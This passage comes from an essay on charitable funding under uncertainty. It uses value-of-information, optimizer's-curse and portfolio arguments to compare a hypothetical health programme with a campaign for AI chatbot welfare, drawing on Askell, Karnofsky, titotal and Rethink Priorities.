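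In her medical example, doctors can't tell which of two diseases a patient has. Each of two established drugs costs $100 and adds an average of five years of life. A new drug also costs $100 and adds six years on average, but this is uncertain, and it is equally likely to add two years or ten. A trial that costs $5,000 would settle the matter. If the new drug adds only two years, the doctors return to the established ones and gain three years per patient. Since there is a 50% chance of this, the trial adds an average of 1.5 years per future patient. The same $5,000 would buy 300 years of life if the doctors spent it on the new drug, so the trial pays off after 200 patients. (The published transcript has 2,000, but this doesn't fit the other numbers.)

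Askell's argument doesn't directly favour the AI campaign, because the campaign's expected value is only about half that of the health programme. Askell (2019), in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, also notes that someone with a sceptical prior may need strong evidence before an option's expected value is much higher than that of doing nothing. More importantly, doctors who prescribe a new drug can see how long their patients live, but a funder who pays for the AI campaign will see only whether companies change their training, not whether any chatbot feels better. Running the campaign would therefore teach her much less than Askell's argument assumes, and research on AI sentience and welfare would have to provide the missing information.

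The value of research also depends on how much money it will influence. The 80%/10% sentience test is worth only about $1.1 million to a funder with $5 million, so she should not buy it if it costs $2 million. Two such funders who face the same choice could buy it together. If a published result also influences other donors, it can be worthwhile even for a small funder. Rethink Priorities' *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders* finds that research can be worthwhile without changing the minds of the most effective donors, since moving others from poor options to middling ones can do as much good or more.

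### Dividing the money

A funder who distrusts her estimates may want to split her money among several projects. In the March 2026 tests of titotal's model, splitting it equally among the charities with the highest estimates reduced the overestimate, but it usually also reduced the number of lives saved. This follows from the shrinkage formula. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the expected true value and the expected overestimate are both fixed shares of the estimate. Splitting the money among the top three of thirty charities, instead of giving it all to the top one, lowers both by about 18%.

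Dividing the money did help when one charity's estimate was ten times as uncertain as the others and the funder didn't know it. That charity often ranked first because of its large error, and a small portfolio also included some of the better charities it had displaced. But when the errors of the thirty charities ranged evenly from 1 to 200 lives, funding only the top-ranked one was again better on average. A funder who knows which estimates are unreliable can shrink them more and doesn't need a portfolio to protect against their errors.

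titotal's model leaves out one of the best reasons for dividing money, which is that projects run out of good ways to use it. The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in 2026, takes this into account. It distributes donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, and estimates how quickly each becomes less effective as it receives more money. In the invented example, the funder should start giving to the AI campaign once her donations have reduced the value of another dollar for the health programme by about half.

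Rethink Priorities also cites humility as a reason not to put everything into one cause, which it thinks would require more confidence in one's moral views and attitude to risk than people can justify. Its model combines 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and concern for the future. Some give no weight to the far future, so the huge estimates for preventing extinction don't determine the whole result.

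The funder could treat her uncertainty about the prior in a similar way. Suppose that, after reading the proposal, she considers spreads of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 equally likely. If she averages the results, the campaign is worth about 4.4 times the benchmark and should get all the money. If she instead allocates a third of the budget according to each spread, two thirds go to the health programme and one third to the campaign. Judged by the average, this split does only about half as much good per dollar as giving everything to the campaign, but it prevents a single wide prior from determining the whole allocation. Whether that is worth the loss depends on how much she trusts the average, and it would be misleading to say that the split maximises expected value.

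### What each policy costs if the figure was right

Karnofsky preferred strong charities with reasonably high estimates to weaker ones with very high estimates. In one of his examples, a person can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that the same money would save two lives through medical research. Acting on the guess seemed clearly wrong to him. He also worried that if donors follow the highest estimate, charities gain nothing by revealing details that might lower their own estimates.

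Karnofsky and Askell disagree less than they seem to. Karnofsky criticised uncorrected estimates, while Askell assumes that the doctors have already used a cautious prior to estimate six years for the new drug. If two corrected estimates are equal, the statistical argument no longer favours the option with more evidence. The argument about incentives still favours it, as does the concern that the correction itself may be wrong. titotal warns that correcting for the optimizer's curse introduces new errors and could make the result worse, and therefore approves of GiveWell's decision to reserve one of its funds for programmes backed by many randomised trials, where the correction matters less.

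The loss from such caution is easy to miss, since nobody sees the good that a rejected project would have done. The next table compares four policies. "Figure right" means that the chatbots are sentient, the campaign helps, and each dollar does 10,000 times as much good as in the health programme. The last policy spends 10% of the budget on the 80%/10% sentience test and then gives the rest to whichever option looks better.

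| Policy | Figure right | Systems feel nothing | Average on the funder's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health programme only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI campaign only | 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half to each | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Test first | 7,200 | 0.8 | 1.16 |

If the figure was right, giving only to the health programme loses almost all the good the money could have done. Dividing the money loses half of that good. Testing first loses 28%, partly because the test costs money and partly because it misses a fifth of sentient systems. If the chatbots feel nothing, testing first wastes about a fifth of the budget. Testing first has the best average of the four policies, but it requires a test that nobody has yet.

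Without such a test, the funder has to weigh a very large possible loss against its very small probability. The chance that the campaign helps sentient systems and is at least 10,000 times as good as the health programme is about one in 200,000 with a prior spread of 1, and about one in 2,000 with a spread of 1.5.
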